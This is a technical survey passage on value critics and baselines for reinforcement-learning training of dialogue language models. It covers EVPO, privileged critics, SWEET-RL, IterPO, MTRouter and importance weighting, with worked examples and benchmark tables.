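EVPO computes explained variance for each group of samples from the same prompt. It uses the critic's predictions as the baseline if explained variance is above zero, and the group mean otherwise. Computing it within one prompt removes the differences in difficulty between problems, which probably account for much of the 0.7 to 0.9 that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured.

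In PPO training on Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps, and the policy learned slowly and erratically during that time. Pan and colleagues also added random noise to a trained critic's predictions on FrozenLake. The policy did worse as the noise increased, which shows that bad predictions were a cause of poor training.

The main results are each method's best success rates during training, measured on 32 test problems with 16 attempts at each. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for mathematics and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for the other tasks.

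| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

EVPO came first on all four tasks. The critic clearly helped on the three multi-turn tasks but made little difference in mathematics, where PPO and GRPO scored about the same. With only 32 problems, gaps of four or five points are weak evidence, but the gap on Sokoban is too large to dismiss for that reason. Switching thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 all did worse than a threshold of zero. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy starts to learn is simpler than switching, and it also sped up training. The main comparison lists no separate PPO run with this warm-up, which might have captured some of EVPO's gain.

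Pan and colleagues prove that the variance of EVPO's advantages is never higher than the better of the two baselines would give. The proof assumes access to the true explained variance. In practice, EVPO estimates its sign from a small group, and the paper gives no bound on how often the estimate is wrong. EVPO also chooses the baseline using the rewards of the same samples it then scores, which can slightly bias the gradient. Using earlier batches to choose the baseline would avoid this.

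### What is known about dialogue critics

Almost all these measurements come from mathematics. The rest come from science questions, programming, games and a simulated shop, where a program can check the result. *TPPO* also tests only on mathematics, number puzzles and coding. SocialRL argues in detail for a critic in dialogue but does not report the critic's error.

The closest work on conversation is *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which studies mental-health support. Its value model predicts what users will do over several horizons, such as in their next few messages or whether they return within a set number of days. Real behaviour is a more meaningful target than a simulator's score. But each user provides only one outcome per state, so we can use this data to check whether predictions are right on average,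 not whether the predicted value of a particular state is right.

The results from mathematics may not carry over to dialogue, where returns could be easier or harder to predict. They could be easier because a user's thanks or complaint is direct evidence of how the conversation is going, whereas an error in a proof can be hard to spot. A critic that makes one prediction per turn also trains on perhaps ten widely spaced states instead of thousands of adjacent tokens, which resembles the remedy for flattening. But the outcome depends on people as well as on the policy, so a critic can't fully predict it by reasoning about the transcript.

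Cost may explain why tests in dialogue are scarce. With 64 conversations of ten turns and 128 continuations from every state, the policy would have to write about 450,000 replies, and a simulator would have to answer most of them. A much cheaper test is possible if the aim is to measure the critic's average error and not the value of each state. With two independent continuations from a state, with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

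$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s) - R_1)(V_\phi(s) - R_2) \mid s\big] = \big(V_\phi(s) - V^\pi(s)\big)^2 .$$

The noise in the two rewards cancels on average because it is independent. Sampling two continuations from each of 5,000 states would take about 55,000 replies. For a critic that is typically wrong by 0.2, these samples would estimate its mean squared error of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.004.

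## Outcomes that the transcript does not predict

Low explained variance can mean that the critic is poor or that the outcome is not yet determined. More training can improve the predictions only in the first case.

### Three sources of prediction error

A transcript can leave the outcome open in two ways. Part of what will decide it has not happened yet: the policy chooses its replies partly at random, and the user may respond in several ways. Other facts already hold but do not appear in the transcript, such as the user's goal, budget or mood. Let $z$ stand for these hidden facts, and let $V^\pi(s,z)$ be the average return from state $s$ with users for whom $z$ is true. With a terminal reward, the critic's mean squared error is then the sum of three parts:

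$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_\phi(s))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(V^\pi(s) - V_\phi(s))^2\big]}_{\text{error of learning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(V^\pi(s,z) - V^\pi(s))^2\big]}_{\text{hidden facts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V^\pi(s,z))^2\big]}_{\text{randomness still to come}} .
$$

Only the part of a critic's error that comes from imperfect learning reflects a flaw in the critic. In the clarifying question example, an exact critic at the second turn leaves 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25 unexplained, so no critic can explain more than 36% of the variance there. A critic that explains 20% has therefore captured more than half of the variance that can be predicted from the transcript, although 20% looks low compared with 100%.

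Splitting the 0.16 into hidden facts and randomness requires one more detail. Suppose that in the uninformed state the assistant always gives the most common answer, which is right for one user in five. Success then depends entirely on what the user needs. In the informed state the assistant knows the need but still fails at random one time in five. Each state accounts for half of the conversations, which gives:

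| Part of the variance at the second turn | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between states that the transcript shows | 0.09 | 36% |
| The user's hidden need | 0.08 | 32% |
| Randomness still to come | 0.08 | 32% |

A critic that also knew the user's need could explain 68%.

If two continuations start from the same state with the same simulated user, half the average squared difference between their rewards estimates the randomness, which is 0.08 in the example. Multiplying a critic's errors on two continuations is a way to test the critic, but if both continuations keep the simulated user's hidden goal, the test measures the distance from $V^\pi(s,z)$ instead of $V^\pi(s)$. It then counts the effect of information missing from the critic's input as critic error, so an exact critic in the example would appear to have a mean squared error of 0.08. Giving the simulator a new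 goal for each continuation would fix this only if the new goals fitted the transcript as well as the old one, which is hard to guarantee.

### Forecasts of human conversations

Research on conversation forecasting gives some idea of how predictable real outcomes are. Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (*Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, 2024) tested language models on eight collections of human conversations, including haggling over second-hand goods, appeals for charity, courtroom arguments and disputes between Wikipedia editors. They cut each conversation at a random turn and asked the models for the probability of an outcome, such as a donation or a personal attack. Their skill score compares the squared error of the forecasts with that of always predicting the average outcome, so it can measure explained variance.

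The June 2023 version of GPT-4 explained 3.8% of the variance when its prompt included the average outcome, and 8.5% after a further correction fitted to about 250 conversations. Llama-2-chat with 70 billion parameters explained less than 3%. Using a forecaster that explains 8.5% of the variance as a baseline for the policy gradient would reduce noise about as much as collecting 9% more conversations.

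These numbers do not show how much better a forecaster could do, because Sicilia and colleagues had no upper limit to compare them with, such as human performance, and pooled the results over all the points at which they cut the conversations. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained on similar conversations had an 11% lower squared error than the 70-billion-parameter model, so the untrained models had not reached the limit.

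The models also underestimated the probability of bad emotional outcomes, such as personal attacks and unhappy negotiators. GPT-4's estimates were about 11 percentage points too low on average. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes this, because annotators presumably dislike predictions of conflict. If so, a critic that starts as a copy of a chat model may at first overestimate the returns of tense conversations.

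Forecasts of personal attacks have since improved, but the improvement may be levelling off. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 discussions from a Reddit debating forum, half of which ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness. The models updated their forecasts after every comment. An older recurrent network predicted the outcome correctly in 62.8% of the discussions, and four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did so in 70% to 71%. Even the model with the fewest false alarms raised one in a third of the civil discussions. The four language models may have scored similarly because the text contains little more information about the outcome, or because they share the same weaknesses.

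A different method can still predict more from the same transcript. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, had a language model write several possible futures for a conversation and used their consensus as the forecast. This beat the best earlier results on English benchmarks. The earlier models had seen the same transcripts, so some of their errors came from failing to learn what the transcripts could predict.

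For a critic, changes in the forecast matter more than its level, because bootstrapping turns those changes into credit. Tran and colleagues counted how often a model predicted an attack and then withdrew the prediction by the end of the discussion. When Gemma2 9B, the most accurate model, predicted an attack at some point, 31% of the discussions stayed civil. When it had withdrawn that prediction by the end, 56% did. The withdrawals were therefore informative, but nearly as many came before an attack as before a civil ending.

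Forecasts can also help identify important replies. After each message from a person in a crisis-counselling chat, *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) simulates ten possible continuations and forecasts how the conversation would end after each. If the ten forecasts differ widely, the next message is probably important. The forecaster was 73% accurate.

Even good forecasts of recorded conversations would not show that a model can compare replies. In negotiation, for example, people may concede once a deal looks likely (Jiang and Wang, 2026, *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*). A model trained on their conversations can then correctly link concessions to deals but fail to predict whether conceding would help to bring one about. Conversations sampled from the policy avoid this problem, because the policy's reply depends only on the transcript and chance. To test such comparisons on people,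 a researcher or a system must choose the move, and the forecast must be compared with the person's response. In an audit of 113 works, Jiang and Wang found only two whose main evaluation did this, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. None of the 25 works on language models did so in any experiment.

### Conditions that make outcomes hard to predict

Several features of dialogue should make a critic's predictions worse. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and most of it comes from research on forecasting human conversations rather than on critics used in training.

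| Condition | Source of error | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early turns | Mostly randomness still to come | Measured in human negotiations and disputes |
| Hidden user goals | Hidden facts | Measured indirectly, by showing the critic the hidden facts |
| Rare successes | Randomness and errors of learning | Measured for forecasts of human disputes, only argued for critics |
| A policy that has changed since the critic's training | Error of learning | Argued, not measured separately in dialogue |
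| Endings decided by the user | Hidden facts and randomness | Frequency measured, effect on critics only argued |
| Endings decided by a turn limit | Hidden facts, if the critic does not know the limit | Argued, not measured |

The clearest measurements by turn come from price negotiations. In *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes*, Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict the agreed price from the first part of a dialogue. The full dialogues averaged about nine turns. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the agreed price. Always predicting the same fraction of the listing price was correct in 56.7% of cases.

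| Share of the dialogue seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models (BERT), combined | 66.6% | 68.9% | 74.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Random forest on prices and word features | 67.2% | 69.1% | 75.3% | 88.8% | 89.5% |

Seeing the first fifth of the dialogue improved predictions by about ten points over the simple rule, and seeing the next two fifths added less than ten more. Most of the improvement came between 60% and 80% of the way through the dialogue, probably because negotiators were by then naming the price they would settle on. The task was also easier than a critic's because Chawla and colleagues removed the negotiations that ended without a deal and gave the models the buyer's secret target price, which a seller would not know.

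The outcomes of disputes are harder to predict, even from the whole conversation. In *I Beg to Differ*, De Kock and Vlachos (2021) predicted whether arguments between Wikipedia editors would go to a mediator, as 216 of the 2,210 in their data did. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the escalated disputes above the others. A random ranking scores about 0.10, the share of disputes that escalated. Their best model scored 0.19 after half the conversation and 0.29 after all of it. Some of what decides the outcome is not in the text. De Kock and Vlachos point out that some editors may not know that mediation exists, or may not want to make the effort.

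Hidden facts also matter for critics in dialogue training. The policy trained by Ma and colleagues did slightly worse on all three tasks when the critic was not given the simulated user's beliefs and mood. The effect could be larger in social role-plays where each character has a private goal, because two characters with opposite goals can write the same opening messages.

Rare successes lower the ceiling on explained variance even if the transcript remains just as informative in relative terms. Suppose a harder version of the clarifying question task succeeds with probability 0.08 from the informed state and 0.02 from the uninformed one. Success is still four times as likely from the informed state. But the rewards now have a variance of 0.0475, the spread between the states accounts for only $0.03^2 = 0.0009$ of it, and the ceiling drops from 36% to about 2%. The difference between the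 states also becomes harder to learn. In 100 conversations split evenly between the states, about four would succeed from the informed state and one from the uninformed state, so the critic's training data may by chance show no difference.

An accurate critic becomes inaccurate when the policy changes, even if the conversations it reads stay the same. If training raises the chance of success in the informed state from 0.8 to 0.95, a critic that still predicts 0.8 is too low by 0.15. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) mention this lag in *LE CRITIQUE* as a reason not to rely fully on a critic, but they do not measure it separately. The nearest measurement is in mathematics, where Shan and colleagues found that their generative critic's error rose when its prompt no longer described the policy.

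People can also end a conversation before the assistant has a chance to succeed. About 18% of the buyer-seller disputes in *KODIS* (2025) ended with one side walking away, even though the participants lost a cash bonus by doing so. In a collection of friendlier negotiations over camping supplies, only 3.5% ended without agreement. In the disputes that ended with someone walking away, sellers answered anger with anger and buyers became angrier still. A critic could learn to predict some of these exits from that pattern, but nobody has reported how early in the transcript this is possible.

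If users walk away unpredictably, the ceiling falls further. Suppose that 13% of users in the example leave after the first exchange, whatever the assistant has done, and that each departure counts as a failure. The chances of success fall to 0.70 and 0.17, and the ceiling falls from 36% to 28%. The 13% is the rate for people in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), which also used the *KODIS* data. In the same study, language models playing both sides walked away in anywhere from 0% to 53% of disputes, so a critic trained on simulated conversations may learn the wrong risk of departure.

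A turn limit creates a similar problem only if the critic cannot predict when it will be reached. If every training conversation has the same limit, the critic can learn to lower its predictions as the limit approaches, because the transcript shows how many turns have passed. If the limit varies, the same transcript can be one turn from the end or ten. Adding the number of remaining turns to the critic's input would remove this source of error.

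### Showing the critic what the policy cannot see

When training uses simulated users, one remedy is to give the critic the user's goal, which is in the simulator's instructions, while hiding it from the policy. Such a critic is called privileged or asymmetric. Robotics researchers used the idea first, with critics that received the full state of a simulation while the robot's policy received only camera images.

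The policy does not need the hidden facts when it is in use, because nobody needs the critic after training. What matters is whether the extra information biases the gradient. It doesn't if, given the state, the hidden facts $z$ are independent of the reply that the baseline helps to score. The policy's probabilities then stay the same once $z$ is known, and the earlier proof for baselines applies separately to each value of $z$:

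$$
\mathbb{E}[U_m\, b(s_m,z) \mid s_m, z] = b(s_m,z) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_m) = 0 .
$$

A reference solution, or a goal or budget fixed at the start, meets this condition at every turn. The user's mood before a reply is also admissible, but the mood after it is not, because the reply may have caused it. The final outcome and a judge's comments on the finished conversation are also inadmissible. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that other conversations from the same opening, and their rewards, are admissible because the policy sampled them independently.

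In the clarifying question example, suppose that the baseline for the opening reply depends on the user's response to it, and equals 0.8 if the user supplied the missing detail and 0.2 if not. Asking earns an average reward of 0.62, but the average baseline after asking is also $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. Answering at once earns an average of 0.38, and its average baseline is also 0.38. Neither reply gets any credit on average, even though asking is better.

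Admissible information can help even at the first turn, where an ordinary critic explains none of the variance. With the hidden needs introduced above, the initial chance of success is 0.9 for the one user in five with the most common need and 0.4 for everyone else. A critic given the user's need can therefore explain 16% of the variance before the assistant writes anything.

Giving the critic hidden facts does not train the policy to act on facts it cannot see. For users with the common need, answering at once is better than asking by 0.08, because the default answer always works for them. For the others, asking is better by 0.32. The policy cannot tell these users apart, so the gradient reflects the average difference, $0.8 \times 0.32 - 0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.24$, the same as without a privileged critic. This also holds with bootstrapping if the critic is exact.

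### Le Critique: privileged critics as baselines

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, comparing a privileged critic, an ordinary critic with the same training settings and the group mean. Both critics predicted the terminal reward before every token and served only as baselines, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Task | What the privileged critic saw | Samples per problem | Order by final training reward |
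| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | Correct answer | 1 | Privileged, ordinary (no group mean possible) |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | Correct answer | 8 | Privileged, ordinary, group mean |
| Predicting a program's input or output | Three other answers and their rewards | 4 | Privileged, group mean, ordinary |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Solved grid | 4 | Privileged, group mean, ordinary |

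In every setting, the privileged critic performed best and had a higher explained variance than the ordinary critic. Both advantages were largest in Sudoku, the only multi-turn task in the comparison. The ordinary critic did worse than the group mean there, and the extra information was enough to make the privileged critic do better than it. The averages cover two or three training runs per method. Both kinds of critic had the same computing resources, but training with either used two more machines (eight H200 processors each) than training with the group mean.

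Showing the critic a solved Sudoku grid adds no information in principle, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution, which follows from the visible grid. The same is true of the answer to a well-posed puzzle. Other samples for the same problem also add no information that an ideal critic of the current policy would lack. The extra input evidently helped by removing the need for a difficult calculation, which reduced errors of learning. A rise in explained variance after showing a critic more information therefore does not prove that the transcript lacked that information. If the extra input is a user's private goal, it could reduce both errors of learning and errors caused by missing information.

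The same work proposes TETHER, a baseline for critics that are not yet reliable. It mixes the leave-one-out group average $b^{\text{LOO}}$ with the critic's prediction:

$$b = (1-\rho)\, b^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, V_\phi(s).$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at zero, and after each batch the procedure moves it towards the value that would have best predicted that batch's rewards. The new weight applies only to later batches, so the baseline never depends on the rewards it helps to score. EVPO instead uses the current batch to switch between the two baselines. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four of its test tasks but still did worse than the group mean on Sudoku. $\rho$ rose highest on Sudoku, even though the ordinary critic had done worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic was poor only at the beginning and that the policy never recovered from the early damage.

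### SWEET-RL: ranking replies with a reference solution

A task tests hidden facts better when the user knows more than the assistant. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a task, called ColBench. In its programming part, the assistant receives a rough description of a function and has up to ten rounds to ask about the details and submit the code. Llama-3.1-70B plays the user and can see the reference code. The reward is 1 if the submitted code passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

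Their critic, which also sees the reference code, does not predict returns. It learns the advantage of each reply directly from pairs of conversations on the same task, one with a higher reward than the other. Let $A_m^+$ and $A_m^-$ be its estimated advantages for the replies in the better and the worse conversation. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_m A_m^+ - \beta \sum_m A_m^-\Big),$$

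where $\beta$ is a constant. Each estimated advantage is an average over the reply's tokens of how much likelier the critic makes the token than a frozen copy of the original model does. The critic is thus an ordinary language model, with no new output layer for numbers. After its training, the policy writes 16 candidate replies at each turn of the stored conversations. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half. This stage needs no new conversations with users.

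The loss constrains only the sum of the advantages in a conversation. If the user's responses were fully predictable, the true advantages would add up to the final reward minus the value of the opening state. Both conversations in a pair have the same opening, so comparing the sums would be the same as comparing the rewards. Randomness in the user's responses adds noise to the reward, which the critic has to average out over many pairs. The critic also has to learn how to divide the total between turns from patterns across conversations, since any division fits a single pair equally well.

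The training data consisted of 15,000 stored conversations by Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the model in training. The success rates are for 1,000 new programming tasks:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Programs that pass all tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic cannot see the reference code | 31.2% |
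| SWEET-RL, critic with a new output layer for numbers | 36.2% |

The full SWEET-RL method matched GPT-4o at 40.4%. Without the reference code, the critic did worse than no critic, so the whole gain over DPO depended on the hidden information. This is the most direct evidence that a dialogue critic can perform worse when it lacks information about what the user wants. However, the reference code also makes it easier to judge whether code is correct, so the result does not show whether the critic lacked information or faced too hard a calculation. The critic also needed plenty of data, and with 3,000 stored conversations SWEET-RL was behind DPO.

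SWEET-RL lacks the guarantee that protects a privileged baseline, because its critic selects the replies instead of reducing the noise in observed rewards. Rankings also discard how much better one reply is than another. Suppose answering at once is better by 0.1 for 60% of users, and asking a question first is better by 0.5 for the other 40%. Asking is better on average by $0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.14$. But a critic that knows each user's goal would rank answering first for 60% of them, and a policy that cannot tell the users apart would learn mostly to answer. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues did not test for this, but their gains suggest it was not a serious problem in ColBench, where nearly every task leaves out details that the assistant has to ask about.

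Both methods need the hidden information to be written down. In ColBench the simulated user always has an exact program in mind, but Zhou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the product. Some people work out what they want during the conversation, so for them there is no fixed goal to show the critic at the first turn.

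## Logged conversations, simulated users and flawed rewards

Real users can't return to an earlier point in a conversation, and replaying their logged messages doesn't work either. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed response such as "yes" or "that one" can stop making sense when the assistant asks a different question.

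Methods that compare continuations from the same state, such as REFUEL and CollabLLM, therefore depend on a simulator. Other estimators can use logs of a deployed assistant's conversations with people.

| Estimator | What it needs | Possible with real users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal reward minus a running average | One finished conversation | Yes |
| Terminal reward minus a group mean | Several conversations from the same opening | Only if many users open in nearly the same way |
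| Repeated continuations | Several futures of one conversation | No |
| Critic as a baseline | Finished conversations to train on | Yes |
| Critic that scores new replies | Finished conversations with varied replies | Yes, but its errors bias the training |

### Iterative policy optimization

Companies rarely update an assistant after every conversation. They deploy one version, log what happens for days or weeks, retrain on the logs and deploy again. Jiang and colleagues designed iterative policy optimization (IterPO) for this cycle. Each round goes as follows:

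1. The current policy $\pi$ talks to users, and the company logs complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For every logged reply $a_m$ in state $s_m$, a program computes the return $G_m$ that followed.
3. A critic $\hat Q(s,a)$ learns to predict these returns by supervised regression, the way a reward model learns numerical labels.
4. GRPO trains the policy on single replies. The policy writes several new replies to each logged state, and $\hat Q$ scores them in place of a reward model. No user has to respond.
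5. The company deploys the new policy, and the cycle starts again with fresh logs.

IterPO, like ArCHer, replaces the rewards with a critic's scores, so the critic's errors can bias the policy. Unlike ArCHer's critic, IterPO's learns only from observed returns, without bootstrapping.

The guarantee rests on an identity that compares a new policy $\pi'$ with the old one:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma^{m-1} A^{\pi}(s_m,a_m)\Big].$$

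The advantages are the old policy's, but they are averaged over the new policy's conversations. If, in every state, the new policy's replies are on average at least as good as the old policy's, as measured by the old policy's action values, then no term is negative and the new policy is at least as good overall.

In the clarifying question example, suppose training raises the probability of asking from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of success from the informed state from 0.8 to 0.9. The first change adds $0.9 \times 0.12 - 0.1 \times 0.12 = 0.096$ to the success rate. The new policy reaches the informed state with probability 0.66, so the second change adds 0.066. The success rate therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.662.

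This assumes exact action values. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version for a critic whose error is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and reply, and for an optimizer that falls short of the best policy by $\delta$:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma^{m-1}\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s_m] - \delta - 2\epsilon\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The experiments set $\beta$ to zero. The right-hand side can then never be positive, so the bound limits how much worse the new policy can be but doesn't promise any improvement. With their discount of 0.9 and a long conversation, the critic's errors alone could cost up to $20\epsilon$.

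A small $\epsilon$ is also hard to achieve, because the bound covers every possible reply. If the old policy nearly always gives the same reply in some state, the logs contain almost no information about the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the tone or length of the logged replies, but then the logs no longer come from the policy whose values the critic should learn, so the regression needs a correction. The states also differ, because GRPO improves replies in states the old policy reached, while the identity concerns states the new policy will reach. Frequent deployment keeps the two sets of states similar.

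### What the IterPO experiments show

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played both sides of six negotiation tasks, and only one side was trained. Each of the four rounds used 400 conversations. The table gives each method's discounted return on new scenarios, averaged over three seeds, at the round where that method did best on its training scenarios. ST-GRPO is IterPO with a discount of zero, so its critic predicts only the reward for the current turn. KTO uses replies labeled good or bad, here by whether the conversation reached an agreement.

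| Method | Second-hand goods | Splitting money | Dividing items | Camping supplies | Job offer | Project alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| PPO on the logged batches | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| KTO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| ArCHer, version for logged data | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
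| ST-GRPO | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

IterPO came first on five of the six tasks. The comparison with ST-GRPO isolates the benefit of predicting beyond the current turn. That benefit was 0.12 in dividing items and 0.10 in the alliance task, but almost zero in selling second-hand goods, where learning to close a good deal immediately was enough. PPO's poor results are weak evidence against PPO in general, since it normally collects new conversations after every few updates and here received only four batches.

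IterPO's performance depends on which round is used. After the fourth round, its score in the alliance task was 0.51, only slightly above the untrained model's 0.48 and below KTO's 0.60. Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping the best version deployed, but a company has to deploy a worse version to learn that it is worse.

IterPO also needs some successes to learn from. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy in the camping task, IterPO raised the return only from 0.02 to 0.06, while KTO reached 0.23. In the alliance task, IterPO raised the same model's return from 0.27 to 0.83.

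These results show that a critic fitted to a few hundred logged conversations can improve a policy without a simulator in the training loop. The improvement may not carry over to conversations with people, because the partner in every round was the same language model, which probably behaves more uniformly than a company's customers do.

### MTRouter: a critic with six possible actions

The coverage problem is much smaller when there are few actions. *MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to choose which of six language models should take the next step in a long task. The more expensive models are better on average, but many steps are easy enough for a cheap one.

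Their outcome estimator predicts the final score from the history so far and a description of a candidate model. Its training target is the logged final score minus penalties for errors, such as invalid commands, from that turn onwards. The logs contain 515,221 turns from runs that used one model throughout and runs in which the model was chosen at random at each turn. Because of the random choices, the logs cover all six models in many kinds of situations. Collecting the data cost about $1,620.

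In use, the system picks the model with the highest prediction at each turn. Apart from the error penalties, this is a single round of policy improvement. The estimator predicts how a run will end if it continues as the logged runs did, and choosing the highest prediction improves on that behaviour if the predictions are accurate.

On ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, MTRouter scored 53.8, compared with 48.4 for GPT-5 alone and 21.7 for random choices. It cost 59% less than GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, it answered 26.0% of questions correctly, compared with 25.1% for GPT-5, a difference well within the noise, but it cost 43% less. So a small critic trained on terminal scores can make useful turn-by-turn decisions. However, the tasks involved programs rather than people, and a dialogue policy has far more than six possible replies.

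### The price of old conversations

IterPO throws away its logs after each round. Keeping them would save data, but the old conversations show how a previous policy's replies turned out. Importance weighting corrects for this. If policy $\mu$ produced a conversation, its weight in an estimate for policy $\pi$ is

$$W = \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\pi(a_m \mid s_m)}{\mu(a_m \mid s_m)}.$$

The users' probabilities cancel if the users haven't changed. The weighted average is unbiased if $\mu$ could have produced every reply that $\pi$ might give. But because each weight is a product over turns, a few conversations whose replies happen to be more likely under $\pi$ than under $\mu$ at every turn get enormous weights, and the rest contribute almost nothing to the average.

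*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses a standard measure of this, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}.$$

Suppose the policy either asks or answers at each turn, and the old policy asked half the time. If the new policy asks 90% of the time, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.8 when the logged turn asks and 0.2 when it answers, and its mean square is $0.5 \times (1.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 1.64$. Over ten such turns, the mean square of the product is $1.64^{10} \approx 141$, so a thousand old conversations give an estimate about as precise as seven new ones would.

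| New probability of asking | 1 turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 30 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 962 | 822 | 676 | 308 |
| 0.7 | 862 | 476 | 227 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 610 | 84 | 7 | about 1 |

The entries are effective sample sizes for 1,000 logged conversations. With real replies they would be even smaller, because the ratio for a single reply is itself a product of the ratios for perhaps a hundred tokens.

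Researchers on task-oriented dialogue faced the same problem before large language models. Their systems chose from a list of actions, such as asking for a price range or recommending a restaurant. Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018), in *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces*, described the choice between two estimates. Weighting the whole remaining dialogue gives high variance. Bootstrapping after one turn needs only one weight, but it makes the estimate depend on the critic. A return with parameter $\lambda$ lies between them:

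$$G^\lambda_m = r_m + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,V_\phi(s_{m+1}) + \lambda\,\rho_{m+1}\,G^\lambda_{m+1}\Big],$$

where $\rho_{m+1}$ is the importance weight of the next reply. With old data, a larger $\lambda$ therefore adds noise in two ways, through the randomness of later turns and through the product of the weights.

Weisz and colleagues used the ACER algorithm, whose critic learns with a method called Retrace. Retrace caps each weight in the product at 1, so the product can't exceed 1. ACER learned faster than the best earlier deep-learning methods for dialogue and worked with about a hundred times as many actions as before.

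Later methods for language models mostly avoid the full product of importance weights. PPO weights only the current reply or token and clips the ratio. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) uses one weight per turn and rescales updates when clipping occurs, which prevented training from collapsing. ArCHer has the current policy write new replies to old states, so it needs no weights but relies fully on its critic. All three methods reduce variance but introduce some bias.

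### Choosing the best of many noisy predictions

A critic can be right on average and still mislead a policy that picks the reply with the highest prediction. Suppose eight candidate replies are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight predictions is too high by 0.14 on average. With 100 candidates, it is too high by 0.25 on average.

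Q-learning, the usual method for training dialogue policies before large language models, has this problem at every step. Its training target for a reply is the reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state. The critic is trained on this inflated target, and its inflated prediction then becomes part of the target for the previous turn.

Tian, Yin and Moens (2022), in *Anti-Overestimation Dialogue Policy Learning for Task-Completion Dialogue System*, addressed this for systems that book films, restaurants and taxis. A common remedy uses one set of predictions to pick the action and another to evaluate it, but it tends to underestimate. Tian and colleagues replaced the maximum with a mixture,

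$$(1-w)\max_a Q(s,a) + w \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where the weight $w$ shrinks during training as the predictions improve. The method did as well as or better than the alternatives and took less computation than averaging several critics. Nobody can take a minimum over all possible replies of a language model, so this remedy doesn't carry over directly. ArCHer's practice of using the lower of two critics' predictions deals with the same problem.

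IterPO trains its critic on observed returns rather than maxima, so the critic itself doesn't accumulate this bias. Jiang and colleagues give a related reason for learning the values of the current policy instead of the best possible one. Learning the best policy's values would require repeated maximization and could soon lead to replies unlike any in the logs.

Selection still favours replies that the critic overrates when GRPO trains on the critic's scores. Suppose the true advantages of eight replies have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the reply with the highest score has a predicted advantage of about 0.16 but a true advantage of only about 0.03. Training would still make slow progress if the errors were independent between batches, but systematic errors push the policy in the same direction in every batch.

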